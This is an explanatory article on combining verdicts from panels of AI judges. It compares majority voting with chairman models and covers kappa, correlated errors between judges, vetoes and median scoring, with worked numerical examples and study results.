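# Chairman models and majority voting in panels of AI judges

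## What are a judge panel, a majority vote and a chairman?

A judge panel is a group of AI models that independently assess the same piece of AI output. Evaluators use panels to grade benchmark answers, compare chatbots and check whether a chatbot's replies are safe. When the judges disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one. The usual rule is a majority vote, which adopts the verdict given by more than half of the judges. The alternative is a chairman, another model that reads the judges' verdicts, often with their reasons, and issues its own verdict. The two rules can produce different scores from the same panel, so an evaluator who reports a score has to choose between them.

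### Why models judge other models

Language models answer in free text, which is hard to mark automatically. A program that searches for the exact wording of the right answer will fail a correct response that is worded differently. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that string matching unfairly penalised one family of models for writing Canadian or British English when the dataset had American-style dates. Human annotators handle such cases easily, but they are slow and expensive. A model judge, which reads the question and the response and then gives a verdict, is a cheaper substitute. Relying on model judges may be premature, however. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that evaluators adopted them faster than anyone tested them.

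Judges return verdicts in three common formats. In a pass-or-fail format, the judge marks a single answer right or wrong. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, gave their judges a trivia question (which Australian did Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon title?), the known answer (Mark Philippoussis) and a model's response, and allowed them to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". In the second format, the judge chooses between two answers. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, showed judges two pieces of advice on the same personal dilemma and asked which was better, and whether slightly or much better. They showed every pair in both orders because many judges favour the answer in a particular position. In the third format, the judge scores an answer on a scale. Under the five-point rubric in Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024),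 *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a response that is only relevant gets one point, and an expert answer tailored to the question gets all five.

### Two votes against one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a museum opened, and the chatbot answers 1974. Three judges check whether the answer is correct. Judges 1 and 2 return "correct". Judge 3 returns "incorrect" and quotes a page from the museum's website that gives the year as 1976.

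This is a split item because the judges disagree. An item is unanimous when all three return the same verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence. It measures a panel's agreement as the share of pairs of judges that gave the same verdict. In the museum case, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement is one third. Every split among three judges with two possible verdicts gives the same figure, whether the dissenting judge guessed or found a document.

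A majority vote on the museum answer returns "correct". The rule takes only the three labels as input and counts them equally, so the quotation has no effect. This has advantages, since anyone can recompute the result and there is no fourth model to add its own mistakes.

A chairman would receive the question, the answer, the three verdicts and, in most designs, the quotation. It could confirm the majority verdict or return "incorrect", which would be an override, meaning a chairman's verdict that differs from the majority vote. If the museum did open in 1976, the override is a correction, because it replaces a wrong verdict with a right one. But perhaps the page Judge 3 quoted gives the date of a new wing, or Judge 3 made the page up. In that case the majority was right, and replacing its verdict with a wrong one is a corruption. Someone who has only the panel's record and cannot look up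 the date independently cannot tell which of the two has happened.

A similar problem arises in fact-checking panels. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had three judges check claims against a file of evidence and combined their verdicts by majority vote. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient, or conflicted. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The file refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease, and the dataset labelled the claim "conflicting". The panel answered "refutes", with a mean confidence of 0.96. It picked one side in this way on 28 of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting", or 18.7%. ("Override" in the title refers to dropping one side of the evidence, not to a chairman's decision.) Xu also warns that a vote reinforces any bias the judges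 share, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that shared errors reduced nine judges to about two effective votes.

### Reliability, validity and the reference label

A verdict can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel judgements agree, and validity is how far a verdict measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take the distinction from the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. A judge that passes the museum answer on Monday and fails it on Tuesday is unreliable. If a judge passes every answer written in a confident tone, it may be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts are invalid because they measure tone. *LLJ Cards* (2026) treats a judge's score as valid if it can be meaningfully interpreted as a statement about the concept being assessed, which requires someone to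 have defined that concept first.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that a judge can be consistent and still be biased. They tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on agreement with their own verdicts when they judged the same items again. The order of the answers also strongly affected both judges' choices. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the answer in a given position half the time. These two were off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

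Norman and colleagues still regard stability as a necessary condition for a good judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) rejects that condition and offers a proof that, on its definitions, neither reliability nor validity bounds the other. The disagreement matters less for panels than it might seem, because neither side thinks that agreement alone shows a verdict to be right. That applies both to one judge agreeing with itself and to three judges agreeing with one another.

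Evaluators measure judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with reference labels, the answers treated as true for the test. These labels usually come from human experts or from a solution that someone can check, such as a mathematical result. In the museum example, a researcher might look up the year in the archive and record it.

Reference labels also contain errors, and some of these labels are decided by vote. Thakur and colleagues had three people mark 1,200 trivia answers and took the majority as the human judgement. Individual annotators matched it 98.5% of the time, but trivia answers are among the easiest to mark. Human annotators agreed much less on the fact-checking dataset that Xu used, and nobody has published an agreement figure for its "conflicting" label. Xu set out to re-audit the dataset's labels but did not finish, and so describes every error rate in the paper as relative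 to the dataset.

### Cohen's kappa

The obvious way to compare a judge with reference labels is to count how often they match. The trouble is that two raters will match fairly often by luck, particularly when most answers deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

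Suppose a judge and a human expert both mark the same 100 answers:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Judge: incorrect | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 72 + 12 = 84 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.84. Each marks 80% of answers correct. If they assigned those marks at random, both would mark an answer correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and incorrect 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. A judge that marked every answer correct would agree with the expert 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

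*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a judge reliable if it agrees with humans on more than 80% of items and has a kappa above 0.6. The judge in the table would meet the first threshold but not the second. Such thresholds are conventions. Verga and colleagues call a kappa above 0.6 moderate and one above 0.8 strong, but they note that opinions vary.

Kappa between a judge and the reference labels is evidence of validity, at least to the extent that the labels are sound, but kappa between two judges is evidence only of reliability. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports both for a panel that rated chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The panel's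 majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as Gemini alone.

Kappa also penalises a judge too little for being stricter or more lenient than the expert, because it computes chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Thakur and colleagues therefore replaced it with Scott's pi, a similar measure that assumes both raters use each label at the same rate. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which takes a majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on pass-or-fail statements, found that its judges disagreed mostly because some were stricter than others.

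Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences on 85% of items in MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance seems unlikely to account for all of it. Even if two raters would agree half the time by luck, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% excludes items that humans called a tie, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

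### Where panels and chairmen came from

The idea of pooling several model judges dates from 2023 and 2024, and the models tested then are now obsolete. ChatEval, a 2023 system that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes, had a "referee team" of models debate a text, then combined their verdicts by a vote or an average. Most later panels resemble the Panel of LLM Evaluators, by Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere. It replaced one large judge, GPT-4, with three smaller models from different companies that scored each answer separately. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, against 0.63 to 0.84 for GPT-4, at less than a seventh of the cost. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. On the set where it did worst, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73,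 still below the panel's 0.76.

In the Language Model Council of Zhao and colleagues, twenty models wrote a test of emotional intelligence together, took it, and then judged one another's answers. Every model had an equal say and no model acted as chairman. The researchers combined the verdicts by majority vote or by averaging. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier scheme modelled on academic peer review, *PRE* (2024), as collecting its reviewers' evaluations through a "chair model".

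Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, popularized the word "chairman" with LLM Council, a small program he wrote as a weekend project and released in late November 2025. In his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), a user's question goes to several models, the models review and rank each other's work, and "a Chairman LLM produces the final response". VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* reports that the council consisted of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as chairman. Karpathy tried it on book chapters and found that the models consistently praised GPT-5.1, whose answers he thought too wordy.

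Karpathy's chairman writes an answer for a person to read. It can combine a good paragraph from one model with a caveat from another, and the reader decides whether the result is useful. The chairman of a judge panel decides the result of a measurement. It has to return a verdict in the format the judges used, and that verdict may go into a published score. On the museum question, Karpathy's chairman could help the user by writing that sources differ between 1974 and 1976, but the chairman of a panel that marks answers correct or incorrect could not give that reply as its verdict.

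### Three things called a meta-judge

Papers also call the chairman an arbiter, adjudicator, moderator or meta-judge. The term "meta-judge" causes confusion. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) defines it as a "judge of judges" and includes models that do quite different jobs.

A meta-judge can act as a chairman by settling a disputed verdict. In one design the survey describes, it either picks the best judgement from a pool or writes a final one based on all of them.

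Another is to produce training data, as in Meta-Rewarding, the method of Wu and colleagues. A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers prompts and scores each answer several times. For the answers whose scores vary the most, it then acts as the meta-judge, comparing pairs of its own judgements to decide which is more accurate. The preferred judgements become training examples for the next version of the model. The method raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, from 22.9% to 39.4%. This win rate measures how well the trained model answers questions, not how often the meta-judge would be right about a disputed item.

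The name also covers models that assess how good a judge is. Such a model checks judgements for faulty reasoning or a consistent bias, or scores each one so that the evaluator can throw out the poor ones.

In the museum example, the training method would label Judge 3's judgement as better than Judge 1's and train a model on the pair. An audit might find that Judge 1 tends to overlook contradicting sources. Only the chairman has to decide whether the answer "1974" counts as correct.

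## When does a majority vote get the answer right?

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group choosing between two answers. Each member must be right more than half the time, and the members must err independently, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. If the members are also equally accurate, the majority of an odd-sized group is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

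If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of items. With nine such judges, the majority would be right on 98.0%.

By the same theorem, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further.

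A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge on the panel when the judges differ in accuracy. If one judge is right 95% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, and all three are independent, the majority is right on 88.9% of items, six points below the best judge alone. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule beats an equal vote when independent judges are equally accurate. When their accuracy differs, the more accurate judges should get more weight.

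### What shared errors do to a vote

Independence is the harder condition to meet, since AI companies train their models on overlapping data and in similar ways. Suppose our three judges are still right 80% of the time each, but all three are wrong on the same tenth of the items and err independently on the rest. The majority is then right on 86.9% of items, instead of the 89.6% it would reach if all their errors were independent. That loss is small, but adding more judges with the same blind spot can never raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

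The standard measure of shared error is the phi coefficient, φ. For each judge, write down 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. Then φ is the ordinary correlation between two judges' columns:

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two judges' error rates, and $p_{12}$ is the share of items that both get wrong. If the errors are independent, φ is 0, and if both judges fail on exactly the same items, it is 1. In the blind-spot example, two judges are both wrong on 11.1% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, and φ is 0.44.

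The average of φ over all pairs of judges gives the effective number of votes for a panel of $k$ judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for respondents who resemble one another. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as the average of the $k$ correlated ones. For nine judges with a mean φ of 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As more judges with the same mean φ join the panel, the result approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 votes in this case.

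This number does not predict the panel's accuracy. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with a φ of 0.44, can produce a majority that is right from 71% to 89% of the time. The majority's accuracy is high if the three mostly fail on the same items. It is low if two of them often fail together while the third is right, because the two then outvote the third. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found in experiments that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

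### Nine judges on four datasets

The most detailed measurement of a real panel is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli of Apple published in May 2026. The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models come from seven companies, and a few date from 2024.

Only 1,000 of the 4,000 test items involved grading AI output. These came from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. Kohli took the other 3,000 in equal numbers from MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. These three datasets are useful because a hundred people labelled every item, and Kohli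 used their most common answer as the reference label.

Kohli also estimated how well the same judges would do if their errors were independent. For each judge, he counted how often it mistook each label for each of the others, separately for easy, medium and hard items. He then simulated nine judges that made those mistakes independently at those rates.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
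|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, a difference small enough to be noise. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because an evaluator needs reference labels to identify the best judge. The nine judges' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so a judge picked at random would probably have done worse than the vote.

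All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the whole set, where independence predicts fewer than one. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A chairman that receives only split items would not receive the 29, and it could get the 22 right only by returning a label that no judge had chosen.

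Some of these errors are debatable. Thirty-six of the 51 items came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity alone does not explain the correlation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

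A better way of counting votes might recover some of the loss. One such method, Dawid-Skene (1979), estimates each judge's error pattern and each item's true label together, without any reference labels. It starts from provisional labels such as the majority vote, estimates how often each judge departs from them, uses those estimates to recount the votes, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

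On AlphaNLI, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting. On MNLI, its accuracy was 70.7%, lower than the plain vote's. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy gave 72.2% on MNLI and changed nothing on the other three datasets, even though Kohli allowed that method to use reference labels. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which sets the weights from the correlations between judges, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. Shared errors hurt Dawid-Skene in particular because it infers judges' accuracy from their agreement.

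### Do newer or larger panels escape this?

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Their mean error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, almost the same as the best judge alone. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority was right on 68.0%, below the judges' average of 71%.

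The same experiment shows why a high effective number of votes is not a useful goal in itself. Hossain and colleagues also assembled a panel of six frontier models and five small open-weight ones. Its effective number of votes was 3.83, well over twice the trio's. Yet its majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, against 93.3% for the trio, because the small models made more mistakes as well as different ones.

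Adding more judges without selecting them helps even less. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the three language datasets Kohli had used and again found about two effective votes (1.97 to 2.23). Choosing the members worked better. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two with judges ranked 15th to 32nd. This raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, apparently because the judges they removed had duplicated one another. The gain is small, and finding the right replacements requires labelled items.

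Other results are mixed. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on marking answers right or wrong, the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations were together worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. I think a panel whose judges are not very independent can still beat its best judge if they are all about equally good.

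Correlated votes also distort claims about statistical significance. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 items, the evaluator has 1,000 votes but only 100 items, so the unit of analysis should be the item. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a test that treated the votes as 1,000 separate observations found a significant difference between the two sets of answers (z = 2.03), while a test that counted each item once did not (z = 1.52). The two tests disagreed in this way in up to 28% of the study's comparisons.

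### When most judges are too lenient

Condorcet's first condition can hold overall and still fail for one type of item. A judge that passes nearly everything is right most of the time if most answers are good, but it does worse than chance on bad answers, and a majority vote of such judges does even worse on them. If three independent judges each catch a bad answer 25% of the time, their majority catches it only 15.6% of the time.

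*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, found this pattern. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and then all fourteen judged it. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 92.5% of it valid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. The majority vote recognised 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

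The researchers' remedy was a minority veto, which rejects an answer if a set number of judges reject it, even when most accept it. With a veto by any one of the three judges above, the panel would catch 57.8% of bad answers. But if each judge wrongly rejects 4% of good answers, the panel would reject 11.5% of good answers.

Jain and colleagues compared the rules by how closely each estimated the share of valid feedback from each of the six models. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points, and the majority vote by as much as 14.8. Much of the majority's error came from missing or malformed verdicts, not from leniency. Almost a tenth of the verdicts had these problems, and once the researchers had repaired most of them, the majority's largest error fell to 4.8 points. With a veto by four of the fourteen judges, the largest error was 2.8 points, and the missing verdicts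 hardly affected this rule.

Even so, the veto recognised only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. It could estimate the overall share of invalid feedback well because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, it would pass about 52 of them and reject about 42 valid ones. That may be accurate enough for an evaluator who wants a model's average score, but it misses too many bad answers for one who needs to find them.

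The number four is also specific to this study. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find it, and a regression that used such labels to estimate each judge's leniency did better, cutting the largest error to 1.2 points. Ten of the fourteen models predate 2025, so the degree of leniency may have changed since.

### When one judge reports a conflict

A vote can also discard the most informative verdict on the panel. Suppose two fact-checking judges answer "refutes" and the third answers "conflicting" because it also found a passage that supports the claim. The majority verdict is "refutes". The third judge found the evidence against the claim too, so it doesn't really contradict the other two, but the vote counts its answer as a separate label with one vote.

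Xu's rule for the fact-checking panel gives some protection against this because it returns "conflicting" when the vote is tied, but it does not help when two judges pick the same side. The 18.7% error rate on conflicting claims covers every case in which the panel returned a one-sided verdict, whether or not a lone judge had objected. Voting is not the only cause of these errors. When Xu tested four newer judges individually, they gave one-sided verdicts on 21.3% to 48.0% of the same claims, although the instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of its use.

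Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence had two sides. The two judges that passed the validity checks for this test recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had earlier given a one-sided verdict. They reported a conflict in less than 12% of the claims where a one-sided verdict had been correct. So these judges could often detect a conflict that their votes had not recorded, and no method of counting those votes could recover it.

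### Scores on a scale

When judges give scores instead of labels, the evaluator usually takes the mean or the median. Suppose three judges score an answer 4, 4 and 1 out of 5. The mean is 3 and the median is 4. If the judge that gave the 1 misread the question, the median is the better summary. But if it was the only judge to spot a serious error, the median hides that error, just as a majority vote would.

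*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on legal consultations, with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Judges do not score models from their own company. A model's final score is the median of the three judges' scores, or the mean of two if one judge is excluded.

Having judges stand aside when their own company's model is being scored guards against favouritism, but different models then face different rules. Suppose two judges would give a piece of work 0.6 and a stricter one would give it 0.3. With all three judges, the score is 0.6. If one of the lenient judges stands aside, the score is 0.45, and if the strict judge stands aside, it is 0.6. Work of the same quality can therefore get a different score depending on which company made the model.

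Judges often score several attributes at once, such as helpfulness, correctness and clarity. The evaluator can take the median of each attribute separately, but the result may not reflect any judge's view. If three judges give (5, 1, 1), (1, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 5), the medians are (1, 1, 1), although every judge rated the answer excellent on one attribute. The geometric median avoids this by treating each judge's scores as a point and finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In this example, it is about (2.3, 2.3, 2.3).

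In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) argue for using the geometric median to defend against judges that fail outright. They ran 13 open-weight judges on three datasets of scored answers. Some failures occurred naturally. For example, when a judge's output was malformed, the software recorded zero on every attribute. This happened to the smallest judge on 33% of the multilingual prompts in one dataset, but the average across all judges was 3.4% on that dataset and 0.6% on another.

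Acharya and colleagues then replaced up to half of the scores with corrupted ones. When the false scores looked plausible on each attribute but not in combination, the geometric median did about 19% better than the mean. When the false scores lay far outside the scale, it did better by orders of magnitude, but this matters less in practice because a simple check can reject a score of 40 on a five-point scale. If all scores stay between 1 and 5, one judge out of three can move the mean by at most 1.33 points. They also found that the mean is the best choice when judges are merely imprecise and their errors centre on the right score.

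None of these averages corrects errors that most of the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median of several judges with the most accurate single judge on seven sets of graded answers. The median was not clearly better on any of them.

### The judge in the middle

Judges can also disagree because they apply the same criterion with different strictness. Suppose a lenient, a moderate and a strict judge check whether a response states a required fact, and the response states it vaguely. The lenient judge passes it and the strict judge fails it, so the moderate judge decides. If the judges always keep this order of strictness, the majority verdict is always the moderate judge's, and the evaluator pays for two judges that never change the result. Likewise, if the judges give scores, the median is always the moderate judge's score.

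The panel in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* partly fits this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than the other two judges, and most of the disagreements involved it. But the judges did not always fall in the same order of strictness. Depending on which judge the researchers left out, the remaining two reproduced the panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of statements, so each judge had some influence. Where strictness does explain most of the disagreements, the choice of judges determines how hard it is to pass. Replacing a lenient judge with a strict one would lower every system's score even if no system had changed.

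### Why evaluators still vote

Voting has practical advantages that do not depend on Condorcet's theorem. Anyone who has the individual verdicts can recompute the result and see how it would change without one of the judges. Counting votes adds no randomness, so any variation between runs comes from the judges. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, that variation was small. Regrading the same responses produced a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points in a system's accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.45 points when the system was asked the same questions again.

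A vote is also cheap once the panel exists, because the judges can work in parallel and no further model has to read their reasons. But the panel itself is expensive. In *SLMJury*, the best single judge was almost exactly as accurate as a three-judge panel and cost a third as much.

Finally, no single model can decide every verdict in a majority vote. If a company updates one of three judges that mark answers right or wrong, the panel's verdict can change only on items where the other two disagree. An update to a chairman can change the verdict on any item the chairman decides.

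## How is a chairman built into a panel?

A panel's designer chooses when to call the chairman, and therefore how many items it decides. The designer also chooses what to show the chairman, what kind of verdict it may return and what to tell it about the majority. There is no agreed way of making these choices. Silva and colleagues found that studies of meta-judges start from different assumptions about what makes a judgement reliable, so two panels that both use a chairman may have little else in common.

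Take the museum answer again. Two judges passed "1974", and Judge 3 failed it, quoting a page from the museum's website that gives 1976.

### When to call the chairman

An evaluator can send the chairman every item, only the items the judges disagree on, or only ties. The museum answer goes to the chairman under the first two rules, but if the chairman only breaks ties, the majority's verdict of "correct" stands. Three judges choosing between two labels can never tie, so a tie-breaking chairman is never needed on that panel. It becomes useful when the number of judges is even, or when there are at least three labels and each judge may pick a different one.

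Only a chairman that reviews every item can catch an error that all the judges share. But if the judges agree on 80% of items, reviewing everything takes five times as many chairman calls as reviewing only the disagreements, and it gives the chairman a chance to overturn many correct verdicts. Some designs compromise by sending the chairman the disagreements plus any items on which the judges report low confidence.

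The evaluator also has to define what counts as a split, which is easy for pass-or-fail verdicts and harder for scores. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 probably don't justify another call, while 4, 4 and 1 probably do. The evaluator has to set the threshold before seeing the results.

### What to show it

Most designs give the chairman more than just the question and answer or just the judges' labels. A chairman given only the question and answer is one more judge with a special role, while one given only the labels "correct", "correct" and "incorrect" has no more information than the vote. In the studies that Silva and colleagues surveyed, the meta-judge received different combinations of the original prompt and answer, the scoring rubric, and the judges' scores with their reasons.

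On the museum question, the reasons matter most because they contain the quotation. But the chairman can check the quotation only if it can open the website or the evaluator includes the page in the input. Otherwise it has to rely on how plausible Judge 3 sounds.

If the chairman receives every verdict, it can work out the vote count. A designer who wants to hide the count can pass on one set of reasons for each label. The chairman then receives one case for "correct" and one for "incorrect", with no indication of which label had two votes. However, if Judges 1 and 2 chose the same label but relied on different sources, the chairman will receive only one of those sources.

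Hiding the judges' names from the chairman is simpler, and it stops the chairman from siding with a model because of its reputation or maker, although a judge's writing style may still identify it. An evaluator who has measured which judge is most accurate might reasonably tell the chairman, but could also use the same measurements to weight the votes and do without a chairman.

### What it may decide

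A chairman may cast one vote alongside the judges, select one of their verdicts, or write its own. Silva and colleagues describe a study that uses the terms "select" and "conclude" for the last two. The table shows what each power allows on three kinds of item. The third is a fact-checking claim that should be labeled "conflicting", but no judge has chosen that label.

| Chairman's power | Two "correct", one "incorrect" | Three "correct" | Two "refutes", one "supports" |
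|---|---|---|---|
| Cast one vote | Confirm "correct" or leave a 2–2 tie | No effect on the result | Confirm "refutes" or leave no majority |
| Select a judge's verdict | Either label | No effect on the result | "Refutes" or "supports" |
| Write its own verdict | Either label | Either label | Any label, including "conflicting" |

A chairman with one vote cannot override the majority on the museum answer. It can at most create a tie, which the evaluator then needs another rule to break. On a pass-or-fail split, a chairman that selects a verdict has the same two options as one that writes its own. But on the fact-checking claim, only a chairman that writes its own verdict can reach the right label.

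In some panels, judges list several findings about an item instead of giving one label. The designer then has to decide whether the chairman may add findings of its own. If the chatbot's answer also put the museum in the wrong city and none of the three judges noticed, a chairman restricted to their findings would have to leave that error out.

### What to tell it about the majority

The instructions can make the chairman cautious or bold. If a chairman without access to the museum's website is instructed to uphold the majority unless it can confirm a specific error, it would return "correct" because it cannot confirm the quotation. If the same chairman is instructed to ignore the count and weigh the evidence, it may well return "incorrect", since only Judge 3 cited a source. The cautious chairman misses a correction if the page is real, while the bold one produces a corruption if Judge 3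 made the page up.

It is also risky to leave out of the instructions how the chairman should treat the majority. A chairman that sees three verdicts may simply side with the two that agree, in which case the evaluator has paid for a fourth model to reproduce the majority vote. The chairman's written reasons may not reveal that this happened.

### DAFE: a third judge only when two disagree

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes a procedure modelled on human annotation, where a third expert often settles a dispute between two annotators. Badshah and Sajjad tested it on factual questions with models that are now obsolete, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the logic of the procedure still holds.

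Two judges, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, each receive the question, the reference answer and a model's response, and return "true" or "false" with a short explanation. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, GPT-3.5-turbo judges the response independently, and the majority verdict is final.

Badshah and Sajjad call the third model in DAFE an arbitrator and contrast the method with conventional majority voting. With two possible labels, however, both methods give the same result. When the first two judges agree, they already have two of three votes, so DAFE skips the third. When they disagree, the third vote decides the majority under either method.

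The equivalence depends on having only two labels. With labels such as "supports", "refutes" and "conflicting", three judges can give three different verdicts, and DAFE's rule would return nothing. It also depends on the third judge working independently. If GPT-3.5-turbo had read the other two judges' explanations, it might have voted differently than it would have on an ordinary panel.

DAFE saves money by requiring fewer judgements. Five models each answered 300 questions from each of five datasets, producing 7,500 responses. The first two judges disagreed on 1,318 of them (17.6%), so the procedure needed 16,318 judgements instead of 22,500, or 27% fewer. Badshah and Sajjad claim "over 90% fewer third-judge inferences", but their totals give 82%. They put the cost of the 1,318 calls at $0.59. At the same rate, sending all 7,500 responses to GPT-3.5-turbo would have cost about $3.36.

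The saving also depends heavily on how often the first two judges disagree. On FreshQA, a dataset that includes questions about recent events, they disagreed on 36% of responses, compared with 13% on the other four datasets. For one model's answers to FreshQA, they disagreed on 44%.

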